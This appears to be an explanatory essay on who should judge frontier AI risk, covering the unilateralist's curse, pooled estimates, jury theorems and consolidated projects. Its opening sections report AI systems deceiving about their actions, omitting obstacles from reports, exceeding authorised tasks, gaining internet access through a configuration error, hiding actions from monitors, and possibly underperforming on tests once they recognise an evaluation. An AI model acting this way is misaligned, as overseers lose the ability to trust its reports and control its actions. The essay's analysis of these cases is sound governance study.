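# Many AI developers' risk judgments or one project's: the unilateralist's curse, pooled estimates and shared error

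## Who judges whether a frontier AI system is too risky

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train them. As of late 2026, these companies mostly judge for themselves whether it is too dangerous to train a system further, let their own staff use it or sell the public access to it. The system might help an attacker break into computer networks or design a biological weapon, or it might act outside its instructions. OpenAI and Google each test their own models against thresholds in a framework the company wrote itself, and each then decides how to respond to the results.

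The number of judges matters, and so does whether they combine their views. When any one of several developers can take a step that affects everybody, the developer that thinks the risk is lowest in effect decides for the rest, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. But combining several estimates of the same risk can give a better estimate than any single one, because some of the errors cancel. Some researchers have proposed giving all frontier development to a single project, which would end the unilateralist's curse but might also lose the benefit of combining estimates.

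### Two decisions in one week

On Monday 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. She described this as a trade-off, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

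Two days later Google went ahead with a new model of its own. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it on Google's behalf as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google released it cautiously, at first only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, because a model that finds and fixes software flaws can also help people exploit them. It promised paying customers access soon afterwards. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* also quotes Google as saying that it takes part in a voluntary US government process for seeing models before release. In October Google published its own assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes a review under the company's Frontier Safety Framework and several sections on testing by outside organisations.

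The models and tests differed, and Google's first step was much smaller than the public release that OpenAI called off, so the two cases don't show that one company is strict and the other lax. In both cases, the company made the decision itself. OpenAI's refusal did not bind Google, and Google did not need OpenAI's agreement. This hardly matters for flaws peculiar to one model. But some of the risk comes from having systems of roughly this power in circulation at all, whoever made them, and one company can create that risk by releasing a system even if another has decided not to.

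Seven weeks after deciding not to release GPT-6.1, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out its safety tests for a model.) According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. Perhaps the fault had become smaller, OpenAI thought its new monitoring made up for it, or the company had changed its standard for release. People outside the company have little evidence for deciding which explanation is right.

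Release is only one of the steps that call for a judgment about risk. In September a research model at OpenAI, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards,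 but they said that they had not verified the fixes. Outside organisations had reviewed OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI made the decision to resume training.

### The estimate and the decision

A developer's risk judgment consists of an estimate and a decision about whether to build or release a system. The estimate is how much good, minus harm, the developer thinks this would do. In the simplest case, the developer goes ahead whenever its estimate is above zero.

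Actual practice is looser, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, illustrates. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. It decided to expand its testing and to pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By early September, Mint reported, OpenAI was saying that the model had reached the critical stage, meaning that with suitable tools and access it could discover new vulnerabilities and work out an attack on a secure system without step-by-step human help. OpenAI still released the model, so its decision appears to have become more permissive even though its risk estimate had worsened.

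A developer can rate a system as dangerous and still release it without contradicting itself. A capability rating measures what the system could do if misused or acting on its own, whereas the estimate that should drive a decision also includes what the safeguards would prevent and what users would gain. The two can differ widely, as in the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi quotes OpenAI as placing the model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and at High, one level down, for biological and chemical capabilities. It was also the first model OpenAI released outside the company with a rating of High for AI self-improvement, meaning the capacity to speed up AI research. OpenAI based its case for release on what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A reader who accepts every rating but trusts the safeguards less than OpenAI does can still think the decision was wrong.

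According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the summary of Google's safety assessment for Argon also "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google reported that the results from its red team (testers who attack a model on purpose) met the requirements for launch. Similar wording therefore accompanied a slowdown at OpenAI in August and a staged release at Google in the autumn. The comparison is rough because each company defines its own thresholds.

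Estimates and decisions are worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways. Better evidence or a second opinion can repair a poor estimate, but neither does much to stop a company that sees the risk accurately and proceeds because its rivals are close behind. That pressure is real. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The unilateralist's curse arises even without such pressure, among developers who all want the best for everyone and differ only in their estimates, which is why the kinds of error in those estimates need names.

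### Ways of being wrong

Suppose that five walkers reach a frozen lake, and each has to judge whether the ice will bear a person's weight.

Noise is error that varies from judge to judge and averages to zero, as when one walker thinks the ice is two centimetres thicker than it is and another thinks it is two centimetres thinner. Bias is error that pushes in one direction, as when fresh snow hides the cracks and all five walkers think the ice is sounder than it is. Errors are independent when knowing one judge's mistake doesn't help you predict another's. The walkers' errors are close to independent if each drills a hole in a different place, but not if they all rely on the same out-of-date sign, in which case their agreement is little better evidence than the sign itself.

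The last two terms describe wrong decisions. A false approval is going ahead with a step whose true value is negative, as when the walker steps out and the ice breaks. A false refusal is holding back from a step whose true value is positive, as when the walker takes the long way round a lake that would have held. False refusals are harder to notice afterwards, because people hear about the walker who fell in but don't learn whether the ice would have held the one who stayed on the bank. For example, if OpenAI was wrong to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, later events are unlikely to prove it.

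Noise and bias both plausibly occur in the testing of AI systems. thezvi lists results from several groups that tested the biological capabilities of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests at the High level came out slightly lower than before. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Part of the spread must come from the groups measuring different things, but some of it is the sort of scatter one would expect from several judges with imperfect instruments.

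Bias is the more worrying possibility. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. The commentator thezvi's best guess is that the model noticed the biology tests and performed below its ability on them, whether or not it did so by anything like choice. Sequitur's result fits this guess badly. If the guess is right, though, testers would tend to underestimate the danger, and their errors would not be independent because they would share a cause in the model. Averaging more tests of that kind would not reduce this shared error.

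### One project in place of several

A consolidated project is the only organisation that trains frontier AI systems in a country, an alliance or the world. This definition follows the researchers Davidson and Hadshar, who examined whether the West should centralise its development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Centralising can mean merging projects or shutting down all but the leader. In either case, development counts as centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Other companies might still adapt the finished model and sell it. Rules that force several developers to follow good safety practice do not count as centralisation, and neither does a regulator that controls who may start a new training run.

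A reader objected to this in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's essay, arguing that development is already centralised in the way that matters if a central body decides who can train which models, when and how. Davidson and Hadshar wanted the narrower sense because they worried mainly about power, and one project with sole control of a very powerful technology differs from five regulated projects. The reader also has a point when it comes to risk judgments, because under strict licensing a single body would make the final decision even though many developers were still building models.

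One proposal for consolidation is a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory shared by many countries and named after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Some versions would limit it to safety research, which would not consolidate development because companies would still train frontier systems elsewhere. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. A US government project would bring American development under federal control. Davidson and Hadshar expect any Western centralisation to need heavy US government involvement, and think it might come close to nationalisation.

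William MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is the most concrete of these. He models it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI for the project and forbid frontier training outside it. MacAskill offers the plan tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

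Under the plan's voting rules, votes would follow ownership, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. That is enough to carry an ordinary decision, but deploying a model counts as a major one, which needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The United States could therefore block a release but could not order one alone. So a consolidated project need not leave the judgment to one party, just as having many developers does not guarantee several separate judgments. But the voting governments might not add anything to the judgment if they all relied on the project's own test results, because they would share any errors in those results.

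Who builds frontier AI is a separate question from who judges its risk. The question here is whether that judgment should lie with one judge, with many judges who each act on their own estimate, or with many who pool their estimates before anyone acts.

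## The unilateralist's curse: when the most optimistic estimate decides

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen of them judge that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harm, goes ahead, and lowers the average global temperature by almost one degree. Even if all twenty want the best for the world and have thought hard about the question, the result depends only on the country with the most favourable estimate. If that estimate is favourable because of a mistake, the release happens even though the other nineteen countries judged better.

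### From one mistaken judge to five

Let V be the true value of a step such as releasing an AI system, meaning the good it does for everyone minus the harm. Nobody knows V, so each of N developers estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus an error. The errors are independent and average to zero, and F(x) is the probability that any given error is smaller than x.

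Suppose V is negative, so that the right decision is to hold back. A developer gets this wrong only if its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which means larger than −V (a positive number, since V is negative). It avoids the mistake with probability F(−V) and makes it with probability 1 − F(−V). The world avoids the step only if all N developers avoid the mistake, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of a false approval is what remains:

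1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose five developers each estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors fall between −1 and +1. A developer approves the step if its error exceeds +1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. If one developer decided for everyone, even one picked at random, the chance of taking the bad step would also be 15.9 per cent. If two developers can each act alone, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2 per cent. With five, it is 57.8 per cent, although no developer has become less careful.

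| Developers who can each act alone | Bad step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | about 0.000001% |

(Bostrom and colleagues put the crossing of 50 per cent at four agents. Strictly, it takes the fifth.)

The right-hand column shows that the curse biases decisions toward going ahead, rather than just adding error. A good step fails to happen only if every developer underestimates it, which happens in about one in 10,000 cases with five developers. Someone who worries mainly about false refusals might like the rule that any one developer may proceed, because it nearly eliminates them, but it also lets most mildly bad steps go ahead.

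The more developers there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value. The largest error averages 0.56 among two developers, 1.16 among five and 1.54 among ten. In the standard example, where the true value is −1, the most optimistic of the five estimates therefore averages +0.16, just above zero. The average of all five estimates has no such upward bias.

The size of the effect depends on how bad the step is relative to a developer's usual error. If the step's true value V is −0.5, five developers take it 84.2 per cent of the time; if V is −2, they take it only 10.9 per cent of the time. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens, is greatest for five developers when V is close to −1. Barely harmful steps almost always go ahead but do little damage, while terrible ones rarely go ahead. The standard example is therefore close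 to the worst case for the rule, and its figure of 57.8 per cent isn't typical. How bad a step must be before it rarely goes ahead depends on how accurate the estimates are. If errors were twice as large, a step worth −1 would go ahead 84.2 per cent of the time.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, includes a proof that the chance of a false approval approaches certainty as developers are added, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so bad that no error can make it look good. The proof does not assume that anyone is biased. If developers lean towards optimism, the risk is higher, but so is the risk with a single judge, so Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate problem. If developers lean towards pessimism, the curse can be useful for a time, because it offsets their excess caution.

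Requiring everyone's agreement to a step replaces the unilateralist's curse with the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic estimate then decides. By the same arithmetic, if five governments can each veto a release worth +1, and each does so when its own estimate is below zero, they will stop the release 57.8 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and suggest that some vetoes reflect honest differences about the common good.

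### Do AI developers fit the premises?

The model assumes that any one developer can act alone. This largely holds for releases in late 2026. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra did not restrict Google. N counts only the frontier companies with a system of the relevant power, so it is 1 while one company is clearly ahead. But the companies need not decide at the same time. If the leader holds back and four others reach the same level over the next year, each could overestimate the value of going ahead, and the total risk by the end of the year is the same 57.8 per cent, unless the later companies learn something from the restraint of the earlier ones.

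The curse is milder for reversible actions, according to Bostrom and colleagues, though people still waste effort reversing mistakes and may notice the harm too late. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot get them back.

The premise that the effects fall on everyone is true of the largest risks but not of many small ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future to systems far more intelligent than people, and that this would be no better for the country that built them first. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice, by contrast, harms the customers who use it. The benefits of a release are also spread less evenly than the harm from a catastrophe would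 be, because the developer collects the revenue.

The assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it is much harder to defend. AI systems and their safeguards differ, and developers tend to think well of their own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) collects examples from company leaders. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic has to work at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to what he saw as faults in OpenAI's and Google's systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) considers two competing teams who each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed.

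Part of the curse remains when the systems differ in this way. Suppose four developers have systems whose release is worth −1, and the fifth has a more dangerous one worth −2. Each developer still has its own chance of wrongly approving a release, and the chance that at least one does so is 51.0 per cent. The model no longer applies if one of the five systems is safe enough to be worth releasing. The question is then which developer should act, and a rule that restrained all five equally would block the good release along with the bad ones.

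Five developers cannot all be the safest, however, so some of this confidence must be mistaken. If each overrates its own safeguards by 0.5, every estimate in the standard example centres on −0.5 instead of −1. A single judge with this bias errs 30.9 per cent of the time, and a group of five who can each act alone errs 84.2 per cent of the time. Moving to one project would reduce the error rate to 30.9 per cent, which is still nearly double that of an unbiased judge.

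Independence is also doubtful, because developers use similar tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. Shared errors weaken the curse. If all five developers made exactly the same error, they would act as one judge and the figure would fall back to 15.9 per cent. The assumption that errors average to zero is questionable too, because some people able to build a technology never do so because they think it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for deciding who should have a vote. Anyone who concluded years ago that frontier AI was too dangerous to build has no frontier system to release today, so the companies that have one are likely to be more optimistic than informed people in general.

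The last premise, that everyone acts for the common good, is false of companies that need revenue and investors, but the argument depends on it less than it may seem to. Bostrom and his co-authors adopted it to show that even a group of altruists would take too many harmful steps. Without it, a developer's estimate includes some private gain, which pushes the estimate upwards, and developers also differ in what they value. The developer that goes ahead is then the one whose errors, interests and values together most favour doing so. A similar problem, the winner's curse, was already familiar from auctions among purely self-interested bidders. The highest bid often exceeds what the item is worth because it comes from the bidder who overestimated most.

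### Racing is a different problem

Writers on AI often conflate the curse with racing. Critch and Krueger describe an unsafe development race as one in which teams compete for wealth or power and take risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. The teams may take these risks even if they understand the dangers. Rendall and colleagues add that building a very capable system is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time for safety research and makes cooperation on it harder.

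If every developer knew V exactly, the curse would vanish, since nobody would overestimate it, but the race would continue, because a company can know that a release is bad for the world and still prefer making it to watching a rival do so. If instead coming first brought no advantage but the estimates stayed as poor as before, the race would stop and the curse would remain. Sharing evidence or pooling estimates therefore helps against the curse, while a race calls for changing what the competitors stand to gain or lose. It is hard for outsiders to tell which is at work in a given case, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra soon after it shelved GPT-6.1.

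A third problem is that more projects can mean more risky attempts. Suppose five projects each take a step that everyone correctly estimates has a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. A single project that took all five steps would run the same risk. The formula for the curse has the same form, which may be why people confuse the two problems, but its N is the number of judges assessing one step rather than the number of steps. The number of possible attempts is large, which matters in the wider debate about how many projects there should be. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

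The most explicit attempt to join racing and the curse is Tan's, which claims to give the curse a formal statement. His model has two players, either of which can deploy a very powerful AI system first. The system is worth V to the player who deploys it (here V is the size of a prize, not the value to the world). Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players suffer a loss D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are:

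Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. With a prize of 50, a cost of 10, a disaster of 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of safety, deploying first is worth 45 − 100 − 10, or −65, while letting the rival do it is worth −100. The player therefore deploys despite expecting a loss, and would do so even if the disaster were ten times worse. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

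Tan then supposes that each player believes its rival is less safe. If the player in the example thinks the rival's chance of safety is only 85 per cent, letting the rival go first is worth −150, and the incentive to deploy rises by 50. In general, the extra incentive is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety, so a developer that fears disaster more is more eager to deploy first. Tan says this formalises the unilateralist's curse.

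Tan's model describes a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, because its players need not make any mistake. If the rival really is less safe, the first player is right to believe so and still deploys. In the curse, a developer goes ahead because it wrongly thinks the step is good for the world, while Tan's player can know that deploying is harmful and do it because the alternative looks worse. His result also requires the step's value to depend on who takes it, which the original model of the curse rules out, and it does not depend on the number of players.

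Tan's mechanism is still a real concern, and it can involve error. If both players think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but the mistake is about the rival. His comparison also leaves out the option of both players waiting, which in the example is worth 0 to each and is better than deploying. A developer has reason to ignore that option only if it expects the rival to go ahead, and the curse can intensify the race by creating that expectation. A company that sees four competitors, and knows how likely it is that at least one will overestimate the value of a release, may decide to go first because it thinks somebody will release anyway.

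### Would a rational developer fall for it?

A company that understood the curse could correct for it. Its decision matters only when every other developer holds back, since otherwise the step happens anyway. It should therefore estimate the step's value assuming that all the others have considered it and judged it harmful. Those judgments are evidence against the step and should lower the company's estimate. Bidders in auctions who understand the winner's curse lower their bids for the same reason.

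Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this calls for. They assume that the true values of steps are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, that errors are as in the standard example, and that all developers use the same threshold. The best threshold is 0 for a single developer, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, so each of the four should go ahead only if it estimates the step's value to be at least one standard deviation above 0. With that threshold, the bad step worth −1 goes ahead 8.8 per cent of the time instead of 49.9 per cent. However, the four also miss a good step worth +1 in 6.3 per cent of cases, which almost never happens with a threshold of 0.

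Both figures are lower than the 15.9 per cent for one judge deciding alone. Four developers who all discount properly can do better than a single decision-maker, even without communicating, because the outcome depends on four separate pieces of evidence. This weakens any argument for a single project that rests on the curse alone. But one developer who fails to discount can reverse the advantage. If three of the four use the threshold of 1 and the fourth acts whenever its estimate is above zero, the bad step goes ahead 21.5 per cent of the time, more often than with one judge.

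This reasoning also leads to a puzzle, which the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer resolved in 1998 in their work on juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. Suppose fifteen developers each run a test that is right 75 per cent of the time, and each plans to release if its own test is favourable. A developer with a favourable test reasons that its decision matters only if the other fourteen tests were unfavourable, in which case its own result is almost certainly wrong, so it holds back. If all fifteen reason like this, none of them releases, whatever the tests show. The others' inaction then reveals nothing about their test results, and a favourable test is again a good reason to release.

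The stable solution is for each developer to act on a favourable test only some of the time, about 15 per cent if good and harmful steps are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A harmful step is then released 43 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent if every developer simply follows its own test, and adding more developers hardly changes the 43 per cent figure. So the claim that more developers make disaster all but certain applies only to developers who do not reason about each other. But even developers who do will release many harmful steps and miss 18 per cent of the good ones, whereas a majority vote among the same fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

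AI companies may not discount their estimates in this way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people usually can, because the calculation requires knowing how many others could act, how reliable they are and how they will reason. Companies would also find it harder to learn from experience than bidders at auctions, who can learn from the money they lose when they overpay. A company will rarely have to decide whether to release an unusually dangerous system, and the outcome of one release is weak evidence of whether its threshold was right.

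### Institutions that catch mistakes

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then also at Oxford, accepts the theory but questions its practical reach. He doubts that a single city would start to cool the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. International agreements usually involve long negotiations in which the parties exchange information and estimates, so the institutions that countries built to solve coordination problems also restrain the curse, without depending on any individual's wisdom.

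He also describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, even though competing researchers may have rejected it, because later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. An optimistic error early on does little harm if somebody else will catch it.

Armstrong makes three exceptions. The first is for small chances of extreme harm, where there is little data, estimates depend heavily on theory and opinions vary widely. The second is for poorly regulated fields, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the third is for new technologies that regulators have not yet caught up with. He names future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

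His drug example gives a useful test for AI in 2026, which is whether anyone after the developer can still stop the step. Google's decision to give Gemini 4 Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders first partly meets this test, because their experience could have changed what happened next. But Google chose the group and kept the decision about wider release. Outsiders have even less chance to stop harm that arises during training or when a company's own staff use a model, since it can happen before anyone outside has seen the system. National regulation would help within a country, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it recreates the problem between countries, because the government with the most favourable estimate is the most likely to permit the step.

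### The record of people who acted alone

Another objection, drawn from history, is that people who defied the consensus have often done a great deal of good. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that another rule favouring conformity would slow progress.

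Bostrom and colleagues, who named the curse, concede much of this. They say it is "not at all clear" that their advice would have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They also give an example of a clear failure. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland. Successes may be easier to remember than failures, so a list of famous dissenters is weak evidence about how often acting alone turns out well.

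Several of the well-known cases also don't fit the model, which assumes that the actors share the same aims. A commenter on the essay argues that Galileo and the Church did not share a view of the common good, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Tubman and the slaveholders did not share aims either. These people were right to ignore their opponents' judgment because their opponents wanted something else. That doesn't show what five developers should do when they want the same outcome but disagree about the facts. Real AI developers share their aims only in part, so the cases are somewhat relevant to them. Ellsberg's case also raises the question of whose judgment counts. He may have been in a minority among those able to leak the papers but not among the public, and a release of frontier AI would affect far more people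 than could make one.

In the 2013 version of the argument, Bostrom and colleagues give two explanations of why acting alone might have worked well in the past, which lead to different advice. The first is that people used to defer too much to authority, so the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independence. If they still defer too much, removing the curse could make things worse. The second is luck. Bostrom and colleagues compare the history of science to one large bet on innovation in which many people took part, and a bet can succeed even if it was unwise when made. In that case, its success is no reason to repeat it with a more dangerous technology. Other commenters on the essay note that new technologies increasingly have effects that are global and hard to reverse.

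The first explanation looks weak for AI companies. A company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and may lose ground to its rivals, so commercial pressure, like the curse, mostly favors release. Excessive deference may be more of a problem for individual employees who think their company is wrong. The essay accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. It argues that the curse matters little even there, because people widely understand the potential harms and well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. Frontier AI developers, however, disagree about how large the harms are, and that disagreement allows the most optimistic of them to decide.

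## Pooling independent estimates: averages, votes and the jury theorem

Five developers who each act on their own estimate will often take a bad step, but combining their estimates before anyone acts gives them better evidence than any single estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the "obverse" of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As a group of independent judges grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the true value, even as its highest estimate moves further away. Extra judges can therefore make a bad decision more or less likely, depending on the decision rule.

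### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem with two premises. The first, competence, is that every judge has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The second, independence, is that whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is. If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of judges grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches one.

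Suppose five judges are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, and the probability of that is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

Five judges vote independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are. There are ten ways to pick the three judges who are right, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five. Adding up the probabilities of these cases gives 68 per cent, eight points better than any single judge. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

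Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so they can't come close to that second figure by voting among themselves. Adding two judges of the same quality to the five would raise the majority's accuracy only to 71 per cent. Better judges would help more. If each of the five were right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 84 per cent of the time, as often as a majority of 23 judges at 60 per cent. In the standard example, each developer is right 84 per cent of the time and a majority of five is right 97 per cent of the time.

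Majority voting does harm when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right only 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. Intelligent people can do worse than a coin toss on some kinds of case, for example when they assess a model that detects a safety test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

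Suppose developers' tests are sound in four cases out of five, and each developer judges those cases correctly 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases the tests mislead everyone, and each developer is right only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, each is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five such developers is right 68.1 per cent of the time, almost the same as in Condorcet's calculation. But a majority vote of 101 is right only 80 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

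The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the two premises. Judges who see the same evidence err together, so their errors look independent only if we hold that evidence fixed. But when we do, the evidence will sometimes be misleading, and most judges will then be wrong. The entry concludes that huge groups are not infallible, though it remains plausible that larger groups usually do better than smaller ones. The case for pooling frontier developers' judgments depends only on this weaker claim, because there will always be too few developers for a claim about huge groups to apply.

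The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen has such an answer, but how much economic growth would justify a small risk of many deaths may not. If it doesn't, developers who disagree about it aren't making errors that a vote could cancel out.

### Averages, votes and vetoes

A vote records only whether each estimate is above or below zero. Suppose the five developers estimate the value of a release at +0.1, +0.1, +0.2, −1.9 and −2.0. Three developers would vote for the release and win, although they barely favour it and the other two think it would be very harmful. The average is −0.7, so a group that acted on it would not release.

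If developers' errors are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of N errors has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. In the standard example, the standard deviation of the error therefore falls from 1 for a single developer to 0.45 for the average of five. A step worth −1 is then 2.24 standard deviations below zero instead of one, and the average wrongly comes out positive only 1.3 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of developers to ten would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.32, so even a small industry can get most of the benefit of averaging.

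The table applies seven decision rules to the same five developers.

| Decision rule | Bad step (V = −1) goes ahead | Good step (V = +1) never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two of the five must approve | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One named judge decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average decides | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Four of the five must approve | 0.3% | 18.1% |
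| All must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The majority and the average are both far better than one judge, and improve on it for both bad and good steps. Requiring everyone's agreement almost ends false approvals, but the group then refuses more than half of the good steps. The rule in the second row, which requires a developer to get agreement from just one of the other four, is perhaps the most useful in practice. It cuts the chance of the bad step from 57.8 to 18.1 per cent, and the group still misses hardly any good ones.

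Averaging does best here because everyone reports an honest estimate. If one developer instead wants the release whatever its effects and reports a value of +10, a group that acts on the average now takes the bad step 99.9 per cent of the time. If the group votes, the exaggerated report counts as a single approval, and the group takes the bad step 12.1 per cent of the time. A majority approves exactly when the median estimate is above zero, and one extreme estimate can't move the median far. Bostrom and colleagues count this as an advantage of majority voting, but they don't commit to that method and note that its known problems may be a reason to prefer another voting procedure. They add that voting reduces bias, as long as different people's biases are at least partly independent.

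### How many approvals to require

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose between investment projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (working paper 1985, published 1986) compares two arrangements. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can take up a project, so one firm can accept a project that the other has rejected. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, and only those that both approve go ahead.

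If each firm or bureau approves a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. With judges as accurate as those in the standard example, the polyarchy accepts 97.5 per cent of the good projects and 29.2 per cent of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 70.8 per cent of the good and 2.5 per cent of the bad.

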